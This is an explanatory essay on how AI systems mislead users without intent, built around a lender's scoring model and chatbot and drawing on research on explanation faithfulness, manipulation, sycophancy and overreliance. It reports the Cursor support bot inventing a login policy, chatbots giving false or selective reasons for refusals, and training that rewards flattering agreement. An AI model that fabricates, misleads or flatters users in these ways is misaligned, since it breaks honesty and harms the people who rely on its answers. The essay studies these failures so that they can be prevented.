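# How AI systems mislead users without intent, and how explanation and documentation can help prevent it

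## How an AI system can mislead people without anyone intending it

Most people who rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system can see its inputs and outputs but can't see or follow how it turns one into the other, a condition usually called opacity. They therefore guess from what they can see, taking a fluent answer as a sign of competence or a figure with a decimal point as a sign of careful measurement, and some of those guesses are wrong. An output, explanation or notice that leads users to a false belief about the system is a misrepresentation, whether or not anyone intended it. Accounts differ on when such influence also counts as manipulation. The problem has grown as the technology has developed. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, could list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis, but most current systems have no such rules.

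Suppose a lender uses two AI systems. A scoring model estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay, and a chatbot explains the lender's decisions to applicants. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that generates text. A woman applies for $12,000 over four years. The scoring model puts her chance of default at 31%, above the lender's limit of 20%, so the lender refuses her. When she asks why, the chatbot replies that she has been in her current job for only eight months. That is true and sounds like a reason, but it had almost no effect on her score. She was over the limit because the loan was too large relative to her income. She decides to wait until she has two years in the job and then ask for the same $12,000. Unless her income has gone up, the lender will probably refuse her again.

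Nobody at the lender intended to mislead her, and no employee wrote the sentence about her job. The lender bought the scoring model from a software firm that had trained it to predict defaults, and the model does that well. Customer service instructed the chatbot to be brief, kind and specific. A compliance officer read a few dozen sample replies and found them clear.

In April 2025, customers of Anysphere, the company behind the coding assistant Cursor, wrote to support because they kept getting logged out when they switched devices. "Sam" replied that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Goldman reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025) that Sam was an AI bot and the policy did not exist. The company was investigating a bug at the time.

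### From an application to a score

Some scoring models are simple enough to follow by hand. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026), Pafla, Larson and colleagues describe an imaginary clinic that adds up points to decide whether a patient with chest pain gets a same-day cardiology review. An abnormal heart trace adds 1 point, raised troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) adds 1, and an age over 65 adds half a point. A clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. Patients with 2 or more points go on the fast track. A 70-year-old with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points. If the troponin result is high, the total rises to 2.5, and a nurse can see why the decision changed. Lenders have long used scorecards and similar simple methods, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes.

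The invented lender replaced its scorecard with a more accurate model made of several hundred decision trees. Each tree is a short chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the loan is more than a third of yearly income or runs for longer than three years. Every path through a tree ends in a small positive or negative number. The model adds up the numbers from all the trees to get a total, s, and converts it into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The refused applicant's total is −0.8, which gives p = 0.31. An automatic training procedure, rather than anyone at the lender, chose the thresholds of a third and three years. It went through past loans and added one tree after another, each reducing the errors that the earlier trees had left.

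Lenders have a real motive for the switch, because a more complex model can turn away fewer people who would repay. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a system of this kind on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. It has 1,650 trees in four groups, a neural network, and a second, small network that combines the five results. Among 5,095 test applicants who did repay, it wrongly flagged 40 as likely defaulters. Logistic regression, which is roughly a scorecard and which people can read, wrongly flagged 570.

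But nobody can read 1,650 trees, and their combined behaviour is hard to summarise too. Pratama and Tseng looked at 100 applicants one by one and found that income pushed the estimated risk in one direction for 53 of them and in the opposite direction for the others, partly because its effect depends on the size of the loan. A statement such as "income counts in applicants' favour" would be wrong for about half of them.

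### From a question to an answer

The chatbot works differently. The lender's software combines the applicant's question, parts of her file, the decision and the instructions about tone into one text. The language model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through many layers of arithmetic with the model's parameters, which are values set during training. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) says state-of-the-art models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. The calculation produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

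The language model generates its explanation without checking it against the scoring model. The lender should add the main factors behind the score to the text, but this only changes the probabilities of the words that follow. "You have only been in your job for eight months" is a likely sentence after a loan refusal because people have written many sentences like it, so the model can produce it whether or not time in the job affected the decision.

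Pratama and Tseng tried the version with the factors pasted in. For an applicant who earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000, their language model attributed the unfavourable result to the applicant's age, income and plan to spend the money on a business venture, all of which had lowered the estimated risk. It left out the size of the loan, by far the largest factor. This is one case with a very small model, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. For *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions in lending, employment and education, and checked whether each explanation had the direction of the three main factors right. The models' scores ranged from 71% to 99%. The most common error was what they call a "plausible falsehood", usually a fact that had helped the person but was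 given as a reason for the refusal because it sounded like one. The two small models did this with more than half of the helpful facts, and the best model with 3%. A better model would probably have prevented the lender's applicant's mistake about the job, but a correct reason can also mislead.

### Where sight is lost

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'* first distinguished three things that keep people from following these computations: secrecy, lack of training and the computations' size.

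Secrecy is the most familiar cause. The firm that built the scoring model treats its decision trees as a trade secret, and the lender doesn't disclose its 20% limit. Even a helpful reply can reveal such details. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that tells an applicant the exact income at which it would have approved the loan, which reveals its threshold to everyone, including competitors.

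Even if the lender published everything, the applicant would lack the training to use it. A standard technical breakdown of her score would list each fact about her with a number such as +0.135 beside it. Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that nobody can expect a loan applicant to know what that means. Many loan officers would not understand it either.

A large model can be too complex for even experts to follow. An engineer can inspect any single tree, or any single parameter of the language model, and still not be able to follow how they combine in one applicant's case. *Brokerage in the Black Box* treats this as a lasting property of large models that comes from their mathematics and would remain even after full disclosure. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) instead distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which is a matter of power, "standard" opacity, which is a matter of processing method, and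 "deep" opacity, which concerns what information the data hold once new methods or more data arrive. The older division into secrecy, technical difficulty and size is more useful for a lender because it separates problems with different solutions. A firm can disclose what it has kept secret, and a good writer can put a technical explanation into plain language. When the problem is size, the firm can only give a simplified account of what the model did, which can be false.

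### Four false beliefs

People who deal with the lender's systems can be wrong about four things:

- How reliable a system is. A loan officer reads "31%" as a precise measurement, unaware that the developer tested the model almost entirely on salaried employees and that the applicant on the screen is self-employed.
- What it is for. An applicant whom the lender approves for $12,000 concludes that she can afford $12,000. The model estimates the lender's risk of a default, and nobody built it to judge a household budget.
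- Why it gave this output. The refused applicant believes that her eight months in the job were the cause.
- Whose interests it serves. After a refusal the chatbot recommends the lender's own secured loan, because the marketing team put that in its instructions, and the applicant takes the suggestion for impartial advice.

How often people mistakenly believe that a chatbot is on their side is an empirical question. An applicant could believe this even if she understands exactly why she was refused.

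### Who needs to know what

An explanation addresses only one of these beliefs, the one about why a particular input led to a particular output. Documentation describes the system as a whole: what it is, how the developer tested it and where it fails. The refused applicant needs an explanation, but the loan officer with the self-employed customer needs documentation, because even a hundred well-explained refusals would not reveal that the tests had included few self-employed people. Andrada, Clowes and Smart write in *Varieties of Transparency* that the purpose of disclosing information about a system is to help people judge whether it suits the setting where they mean to use it. They add that different groups may need different information even when making the same sort of judgement.

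In standard terms, a developer builds the system, a deployer puts it into service, a user works with its outputs, and an affected person is someone the outputs are about. In the example, a software firm developed the scoring model, an AI company developed the language model, and the lender deploys both. Loan officers are users of the score. The applicant is affected by the score and uses the chatbot, so she needs protection in both roles. The software firm has the test results, the lender knows its own limit and what it told the chatbot to do, the loan officer sees a percentage, and the applicant sees a chat window. Because knowledge is divided this way, the applicant can end up with a false belief even though no one lied.

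Governments expect explanations to help because they give people something to check and, if necessary, dispute. Under Principle 1.3 of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, those who build or run AI systems should inform people about the systems' capabilities and limitations. "Where feasible and useful", they should also give the factors or logic behind an output so that the people it affects can understand it, and those it harms should get enough information to challenge it. The commentary in the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* acknowledges that requiring explainability may reduce accuracy for some systems. Martens and colleagues have a more basic worry, that the explanation itself may mislead. An explanation of a credit decision may cite employment stability when the model never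 used it, or give the presentable factors and omit an embarrassing one. It may also give people an illusion of understanding, so that they follow a bad output more confidently than they would without an explanation. Applicants can also easily mistake an explanation of why the system refused them credit for an explanation of why they are a poor credit risk.

An explanation can be true and still mislead someone by leaving out other reasons for a decision. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family in the United States that applies for public housing but has assets above the limit and already owns a suitable home. Either fact alone makes the family ineligible. The language model's explanation correctly cites the assets but omits the home, so a family that reduces its assets and reapplies is refused again. Arunkumar V had 20 language models explain refusals,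 most of which had several independent grounds. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete and true reason, 37% cited too few facts for changing them to reverse the decision. For the strongest models, changing the cited facts could reverse the decision in 92% to 99% of cases.

Pratama and Tseng found a subtler version of this problem in their credit data. Their model relies heavily on a loan grade from A to G, which already reflects any earlier default, so the default itself ranks sixteenth out of 17 factors. A refusal notice that lists the top factors would omit the default and be, in their words, "accurate about the model and still misleading about the decision". Lenders also cannot count on applicants to notice errors. In an experiment for *Credit where credit is due*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority asked people to spot errors in credit decisions. The type of explanation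 affected how well they judged the decisions, and the effect differed between errors in the applicant's data and errors in the algorithm's logic.

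## Deciding what counts as unintended manipulation or misrepresentation

A lender that wants to avoid misleading applicants must first decide what counts as misleading them. Nearly everything it shows them influences them, and some of it will always be wrong. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss proposals to treat all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. They object that a program that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises would then count as manipulative, even though it has to influence the pupil to be useful. A rule that required proof of a plan to deceive would be too narrow, because the applicant whom the chatbot misled about her job would have no grounds for complaint.

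The standard also determines which remedies look adequate. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that a disclaimer may work against hidden influence but fail against influence that bypasses people's reasoning. A lender that counts only hidden influence as manipulation might add the line "You are talking to an AI" and assume that is enough.

Misrepresentation is easier to judge than manipulation because it depends only on whether users are led to a false belief. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes three ways a language model can mislead. Fabrication is false content, such as the login policy that Cursor's support bot made up. Omission leaves out something true and relevant. Pragmatic distortion is a true statement that misleads through its framing, emphasis or implications. Suppose the chatbot tells the refused applicant, "We approve most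 people who have been in their jobs for years." That may be true, but she will conclude that she was refused because of how long she had been in her job.

Carroll and colleagues report broad agreement that a deceiver intends someone to believe what the deceiver thinks is false. But some researchers define deception by behaviour alone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses Park and colleagues' definition of AI deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, the AI need not have beliefs or goals. Manipulation is broader still, because someone can exploit another person's guilt or fear without causing any false beliefs.

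### What makes an influence manipulative

Perhaps the most influential account, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. One of the paper's examples is a bank that targets financially desperate people with advertisements for high-interest loans. Persuasion, by contrast, offers reasons that the person can weigh, while coercion openly leaves only one reasonable option. Nudges, which are changes to the way a choice is presented, may or may not be manipulative. Susser and colleagues see nothing manipulative in a nutrition label, but they find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates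 people by putting healthy food at eye level.

Under this definition, manipulation requires intent, but an influence can become hidden without anyone planning it. In *Invisible Influence* (2019), Susser argues that people stop noticing a tool once they are used to it, as someone hammering focuses on the nail and not the hammer. A loan officer who has opened the same screen every morning for a year may likewise use the percentage at the top without noticing it.

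Klenk doubts that manipulation has to be hidden. Buyers at a house viewing may know why the estate agent has filled the kitchen with the smell of fresh cookies. People who have to struggle through page after page to cancel a subscription usually know what the company is doing. Defining manipulation as hidden also suggests that victims should learn to spot it, even though regulators could restrain the people responsible.

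Wang's *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) treats manipulation as exploiting people's vulnerabilities to steer them towards the manipulator's ends. This does not require secrecy, so a powerful organisation can do it openly. Wang leaves it unclear whether the organisation must plan the manipulation or may simply benefit from it.

*Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (Klenk, 2023) defines manipulation by looking at the influencer rather than the target. On this "indifference view", influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective but is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. The influence must have some goal, so pure accidents do not count. A politician manipulates voters by choosing a photograph of foreign-looking people because it will stir up hatred. A firm manipulates people by showing them whatever holds their attention, even if it wishes them no harm. Klenk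 accepts the odd consequence that a sincere explanation is not manipulative even if it leaves everyone confused, while a message chosen only to raise sales is manipulative even if it happens to inform people well.

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one definition. They describe four features that a definition might include, each with its own difficulty:

- Incentives. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. But it may never act on the incentive.
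- Intent. The system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Researchers don't agree on how to measure this. Without it, however, a definition could cover something harmful that a system did once while trying out actions.
- Covertness. The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires this, because influence that someone knows about and accepts is persuasion. They can't say in general how much she must be unaware of.
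- Harm. On one definition, the person would have been better off without the influence. To apply it, someone has to judge how she would have changed anyway and which changes are bad, and people disagree about that.

Intent in this list means the system's intent, and it doesn't imply that the system has a mind. The designers' intent is separate, and Carroll and colleagues are concerned with manipulation that designers did not intend. The lender therefore has to ask both whether anyone on its staff planned an effect and whether the system's behaviour is organised around producing it. The indifference view doesn't require either kind of intent. Klenk suggests asking whether the function of a means of influence, such as the "watch next" button on a video site, is to reveal reasons or merely to get people to do something.

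### Whether accurate disclosure can manipulate

Most of the trouble so far has come from false or incomplete information. Wang argues that accurate information can manipulate people too, using the example of FICO, a credit score that over 90% of American lenders use. As Klenk reconstructs it, the argument runs as follows:

1. The public can find out what kinds of data go into the score, where they come from and which facts count.
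2. From this, people learn what a good borrower does, such as paying bills on time, and they adapt because a good score brings rewards.
3. They gradually come to see these norms as natural and necessary, and the score as scientific and neutral. They become less likely to see it as arbitrary, discriminatory or unfair.
4. Lenders, who have much more power than borrowers, benefit from this. They can charge disciplined borrowers higher interest with less risk of default.
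5. To exploit people's weaknesses in order to steer them towards one's own ends is manipulation.

The conclusion is that openness about the score can itself be manipulation.

Klenk thinks Wang's conclusion is right but the argument fails. People treat norms as objective all the time, often to their advantage. If that were a vulnerability, other universal traits, such as the tendency to help one another, would seem to be vulnerabilities too. Accepting norms uncritically also has drawbacks whether or not a powerful lender profits, so it is unclear why the difference in power should matter, as Wang insists.

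Klenk argues against the suggestion that openness leads to exploitation even if it doesn't itself exploit people, because the information is accurate and people who pay on time do improve their scores. If the scoring system is unfair, it was already unfair before anyone explained it, and the explanation leaves borrowers no worse off. The last premise, that exploiting a weakness amounts to manipulation, is also doubtful. A manager who openly threatens to ruin an employee's career exploits a weakness, but that would not be manipulation according to *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018), from which Wang borrowed the definition. It describes manipulation as hidden influence at its core, and treats exploiting weaknesses as a means to it.

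The claim that borrowers are no worse off is the weakest part of this reply, because it compares them only with their present situation. If openness makes an unfair system last longer, borrowers are worse off than they would otherwise have been, which counts as harm under the definition Carroll and colleagues cite. Whether openness prolongs such systems is an empirical question. Klenk knows of no evidence that secrecy would serve borrowers better and finds it hard to believe that it would.

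Klenk repairs the argument by replacing its last premise with the indifference view. Whether FICO manipulates people then depends on why it chose its particular way of being open. Suppose a company decides to explain its algorithm because that is the right thing to do, and must choose between text and short videos. It is manipulating people if it chooses videos to win favour with users and academics, but not if it chooses them because people will understand them better. Other suspect reasons include satisfying a regulator and using whatever explanation tool came with the software. The repaired argument is sounder, but it shows only that accurate disclosure can be manipulative, not that FICO's is, because Klenk leaves the company's reasons open.

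Ulrik Franke raised a different doubt in a reply to Wang, about how much people should mind even if openness shapes them in this way. A norm isn't bad just because someone constructed it. Franke borrows the philosopher Robert Nozick's test of whether a person would still want to do something just as much if she knew what had caused her to want it. A borrower who learns that lenders reward punctual payment because they would otherwise go bankrupt may well keep paying on time. If she learns that the score tolerates extra card debt because lenders make their money from the interest, she may decide to pay cash. People will react differently, so on Franke's view they can reasonably differ about how much to care.

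Wang answered in 2023 that this is a political matter as well as a personal one. Nobody has to reflect on every purchase, but a democracy needs people who are able to reflect when they want to. A system can also be unjust even if the people in it are happy. Franke's test is still useful to the lender, which can ask whether applicants would follow the chatbot's advice if they knew the reasons for it.

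### Pitfalls and dark patterns

A "dark pattern" is an interface deliberately designed to trick users. In *Explainability pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) use the term "explainability pitfall" for an unanticipated negative effect of adding an explanation to an AI system, which arises without anyone intending to manipulate users. For example, users may trust the system too much or overestimate what it can do. A pitfall becomes a dark pattern when someone uses it deliberately to trick users.

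Their case study comes from an earlier experiment by Ehsan and colleagues. Participants imagined that they were space explorers trapped under a dome, and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and lava to fetch food. The robots' actions were identical, but one robot gave reasons in ordinary language, another only announced what it was doing, and the third displayed only numbers. These were "Q-values", which estimate how good each available move is but don't show why, and nobody told the participants what they were.

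The researchers included the numbers as a baseline and did not expect them to increase trust, but they did. Participants with a background in AI associated numbers with logical thinking. They rated the robot that gave numbers as more intelligent although they understood it least, and many thought they would be able to use the numbers later. Participants without that background took their inability to understand the numbers as a sign of the robot's intelligence. Since the robots behaved identically, the difference must have come from the presentation. The participants only watched videos, so the study shows what they thought of the robots, not how they would have relied on them. A lender that puts "+0.135" beside a fact about an applicant runs a similar risk of gaining trust through numbers that people don't understand.

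Ehsan and Riedl don't accept lack of intent as an excuse. They want designers to look for pitfalls, because users who fall into them may never realize it. Once researchers have described a pitfall in print, developers can't as easily call it unforeseeable.

Many cases fall between accident and deliberate deception. In *When Explanations Deceive*, Tekkesinoglu (2026) distinguishes unintentional deception, which stems from the limits of an explanation method or from human factors, from intentional deception by fabrication, concealment or manipulation. Tekkesinoglu also arranges cases by degree of intent and action, which shows a grey area where people know a method's limitations and wilfully ignore or exploit them. Suppose the lender's compliance officer discovers that the chatbot sometimes cites facts that played no part in a decision, and leaves the problem unfixed because complaints have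 fallen. The lender can no longer call the false reasons an accident, even though nobody planned them. Tekkesinoglu warns that auditors and regulators struggle to tell such conduct from a good-faith choice of method.

### Four hard cases

An explanation can reassure people without informing them. For example, a lender's chatbot might tell a refused applicant that the lender "considered a wide range of factors relevant to responsible lending", which is true but doesn't tell her why she was refused. *Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 50 people chose a route on a map, saw an AI assistant's recommendation and chose again. One assistant talked truthfully and at length about things like topography and traffic signals, but added no information about the routes. It changed people's choices more than 43% of the time, although the route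 it recommended was typically longer. Another assistant gave no explicit explanation and ranked the routes by speed in a table. It persuaded people to take a bad recommendation only 10.7% of the time. The researchers designed the talkative assistant to mislead, so the experiment shows that empty explanations can persuade people, but not how often firms use them without meaning to mislead.

The lender's sentence is not manipulation under the hidden-influence account if the staff wrote it without meaning to exploit anyone. It is still manipulation under the indifference view if they chose it to calm people rather than to inform them. The indifference view gives the better answer here, because the sentence only reassures people.

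**A true but selective reason.** Another of the assistants that Masters and colleagues tested compared its route only with slower ones, and it also succeeded more than 43% of the time. But selection alone can't be the fault, since every short explanation leaves something out. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou note in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* that the same decision can be explained in several ways, so whoever explains it has a choice. A lender might choose with an applicant's needs in mind and pick the factors she can change. If it instead picks the factors least likely to provoke a complaint, the indifference view counts that as manipulation because the choice disregards her needs. Even the well-meant selection can be a misrepresentation if it leads the applicant to think the list is complete. The lender could prevent that by telling her that other factors also counted against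 her.

The loan officer's screen shows "31% (estimate)", but officers still treat the figure as exact. If the lender added the word "estimate" in a sincere attempt to inform them, this is not manipulation on either the hidden-influence or the indifference account, but it is still a misrepresentation because the screen as a whole leaves officers with a false belief. Klenk cites research in which telling people that an advertisement was personalised did not significantly alter their decisions, so the lender can't assume that officers have taken in a warning just because it appears on the screen. If the lender learns that officers ignore the word and keeps it only for legal protection, the case falls into Tekkesinoglu's grey area.

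**A chatbot can agree with a user because its training rewarded agreement.** The refused applicant writes that she will reapply once she has two years in her job, and the chatbot calls this a sensible plan. Companies commonly train chatbots on human feedback. People judge replies, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training adjusts the chatbot to score well with that model. Carroll and colleagues point out that this probably gives the chatbot an incentive to win approval by any means, including manipulation.

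So there is an incentive, the applicant is unaware of it, and she loses 16 months. Intent is unclear, because researchers have no agreed way to tell whether the model plans its effect on her. If nobody at the AI company wanted this result, Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation. On the indifference view it can be manipulation, because training favoured agreeable replies for the approval they won and not for the reasons they gave. Park and colleagues include such flattery, known as sycophancy, among their examples of AI deception. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* adds that a deceptive outcome doesn't show that deception explains the model's behaviour. The AI company needs to know why the model behaved this way to retrain it, but the lender already has enough evidence to correct what its chatbot tells applicants.

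### Whether unintended manipulation is only error

A sceptic may say that manipulation is an accusation, so if nobody meant to steer the applicant, the chatbot just made a mistake. This is right for many outputs. Even the indifference view excludes purely accidental influence. If the chatbot gave the false reason about the applicant's job only because people often write such sentences after a loan refusal, that was an error rather than manipulation.

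But some misleading outputs persist because of their effect on people. Klenk gives the example of automated A/B testing, in which software tries different versions of a web page on visitors and adopts the most effective one. The winning version may contain a dark pattern that the site's owner never asked for. The owner meant to influence visitors, but not by that method. Suppose the lender tests two versions of its chatbot this way and keeps the one that draws fewer complaints. That version draws fewer because it gives people pleasant false reasons. Correcting the reply would be enough for an ordinary error, but here the next round of testing would favour pleasant false reasons again, so the lender has to change what it tests for.

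The sceptic still has a point about blame. Klenk admits that it is unsettled whose motives count when a company exerts the influence. But the lender can establish that it has misled an applicant, and correct the error, without answering that question. Carroll and colleagues note that most American law on deceptive trade practices doesn't require proof of intent either.

### A working test

Someone who has to judge a particular output can ask four questions:

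1. Is the belief false? The reviewer writes down what users believe after seeing the output and compares it with the facts about the system.
2. Did the design produce it? The cause may be the wording, the layout, the training or something the maker left out, as opposed to a belief that users already held.
3. Could the maker have foreseen it? Published research, complaints and a simple trial with users all count as warnings.
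4. Did it change what the user did?

If the answers to the first two questions are yes, the output is a misrepresentation and the maker should correct it, whatever the other answers are. The third question helps decide how much the maker is to blame, and the fourth helps decide how urgent the correction is. The test does not catch manipulation that leaves people's beliefs true, such as a cancellation process that wears customers down. To catch such cases, the reviewer also has to ask why the maker chose this design over one that would have helped people decide.

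For the refused applicant, the answer to all four questions is yes. The compliance officer could have caught the false reason by comparing the sample replies with the scoring model's results. That false reason has led the applicant to wait to reapply when she could be asking for a smaller loan.

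## Finding what users wrongly believe about a system

The working test begins with what users believe, so the lender has to ask them. It can't learn this by rereading its own text, because its staff already know what the 31% means and what the chatbot is for. A sentence that misleads an applicant can look clear to staff, as it did to the compliance officer who read the sample replies. The lender will ask better questions if it knows how people usually form beliefs about a system whose workings they can't see.

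### Cues that users take for evidence

Users judge a reply partly by how well it reads and whether it gives any reasons. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) recognised fewer errors as chatbots' answers became more fluent and plausible. Kim and colleagues, as summarised in *PaperTrail* (2026), found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

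People trust AI answers more when they include links to sources, even though they rarely check the links. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment on AI-written search summaries with 4,927 American adults. Reference links raised trust in the summaries, and their validity made no difference. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and attached citations to some of the answers. Some of these citations were random web addresses taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, although relevant citations raised trust further. Participants could hover over a citation to see its address, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations.

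The wording and length of an AI system's explanation also affect how much people trust its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. For 179 of them, the researchers varied whether the accompanying text said the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and whether it included a long explanation, a short one or none. People gave higher estimates when the wording was surer and when the text was longer. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with a long explanation than with only a statement of confidence.

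This doesn't mean the lender should cut its replies to one sentence. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers that GPT-5 had written to critical-thinking questions. The researchers planted a wrong conclusion in seven of the answers and left the reasoning before it intact. They estimated that participants had a 54% chance of catching the error in a medium-length answer, compared with 25% in a short one and 31% in a long one. Only seven wrong answers were spread over the three lengths, so the particular questions may explain this pattern just as well as length does.

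People have some ability to tell good AI advice from bad on subjects they know something about. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had undergraduates answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI advisor that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first discussion, which was about a question the student felt confident on, students whose answer differed from the advisor's switched to its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. On the questions they felt least sure about, this difference disappeared. The refused applicant is in a similar position to students facing those questions, because she knows nothing about the scoring model that she could check the chatbot's reply against.

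### Believing that one understands

People also overestimate how well they understand how things work. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which participants first rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

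One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. That person wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. A loan officer who knows where to find the percentage and what happens above 20% may likewise say she understands the scoring model. Easy access to answers may make this illusion of understanding worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests people may feel they know whatever they could quickly get from a search engine or an AI.

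An explanation can make people feel they understand a system without helping them understand it much better. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Chromik and colleagues found that people who had seen explanations of a model felt they understood its behaviour but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. People also read more into an explanation than it contains. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) calls this making unwarranted generalisations about what remains unknown. For example, if the chatbot correctly tells the applicant that her loan was too large for her income, she may conclude that the lender would accept any smaller amount, even though the chatbot didn't say so.

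Researchers often check understanding by asking people to predict what a model will do or to find its errors. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) points out that such tests don't directly establish whether people understood the explanation. An applicant might predict the model's next decision correctly by luck, or from general knowledge about loans, while misreading the chatbot's explanation. The lender therefore also has to ask her what she thought the reply meant.

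### Guessing from one task to another

Users see a system do a few things and infer what else it can do. If a chatbot correctly tells a loan applicant when she applied, she may assume it can explain just as reliably why the lender refused her. The date came from her file, but the explanation may not be based on any record, and both answers look the same on the screen.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show why users' wrong beliefs matter even when a system is good. One hypothetical model can do arithmetic and nothing else. Another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at ordinary single-variable calculus. The second model is better, but someone who tries the first will probably learn to use it only for arithmetic, where it is always right. Someone who sees the second solve a hard calculus problem will probably trust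 it with all of mathematics. If that person asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

To study such inferences, the researchers collected 18,972 examples covering 79 kinds of task, from law and economics to logic puzzles. A participant first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. The participant then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that would. It predicted a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one, which suggests that people learn more from seeing a model fail than from seeing it succeed.

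Vafa and colleagues then compared people's predicted beliefs with the actual performance of eight models. How sure a user needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, it makes sense to use the model only when the chance of a right answer is at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 matched people's expectations better than any other model. At 99% it matched them worst, because people who had seen it succeed became too confident. However, scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best model, and the beliefs were the small model's estimates of what people would think. The study is better evidence that people generalise in predictable ways than that stronger models mislead them more.

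Other work helps explain what people project onto these systems. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for language models. It also documents "self-projection", where people expect the AI to choose as they would. An applicant who would never recommend a loan for the sake of a commission may therefore not suspect that the chatbot's recommendation came from the marketing team. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that short videos about language models changed which mental capacities people believed the models might have and, to some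 extent, how much people relied on them.

### Measuring misplaced reliance

To find out how much harm these habits do, the lender can show people a set of replies, some right and some wrong, and count which ones they accept. Three rates follow from the counts:

- Overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers
- Underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers
- False trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

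The last definition comes from Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Suppose the chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and users accept 72 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Overreliance is 15/20, or 75%. Underreliance is 8/80, or 10%. False trust is 15/87, or 17%. Now suppose the same users accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, but the chatbot is right only half the time.

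| | 80 of 100 answers right | 50 of 100 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 | 45 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15 | 37.5 |
| Overreliance | 75% | 75% |
| Underreliance | 10% | 10% |
| False trust | 17% | 45% |
| Answers judged correctly | 77 | 57.5 |

False trust has risen from 17% to 45% although nobody has become more gullible. If a is the share of answers that are right, o is overreliance and u is underreliance, then

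false trust = o(1 − a) / [o(1 − a) + (1 − u)a].

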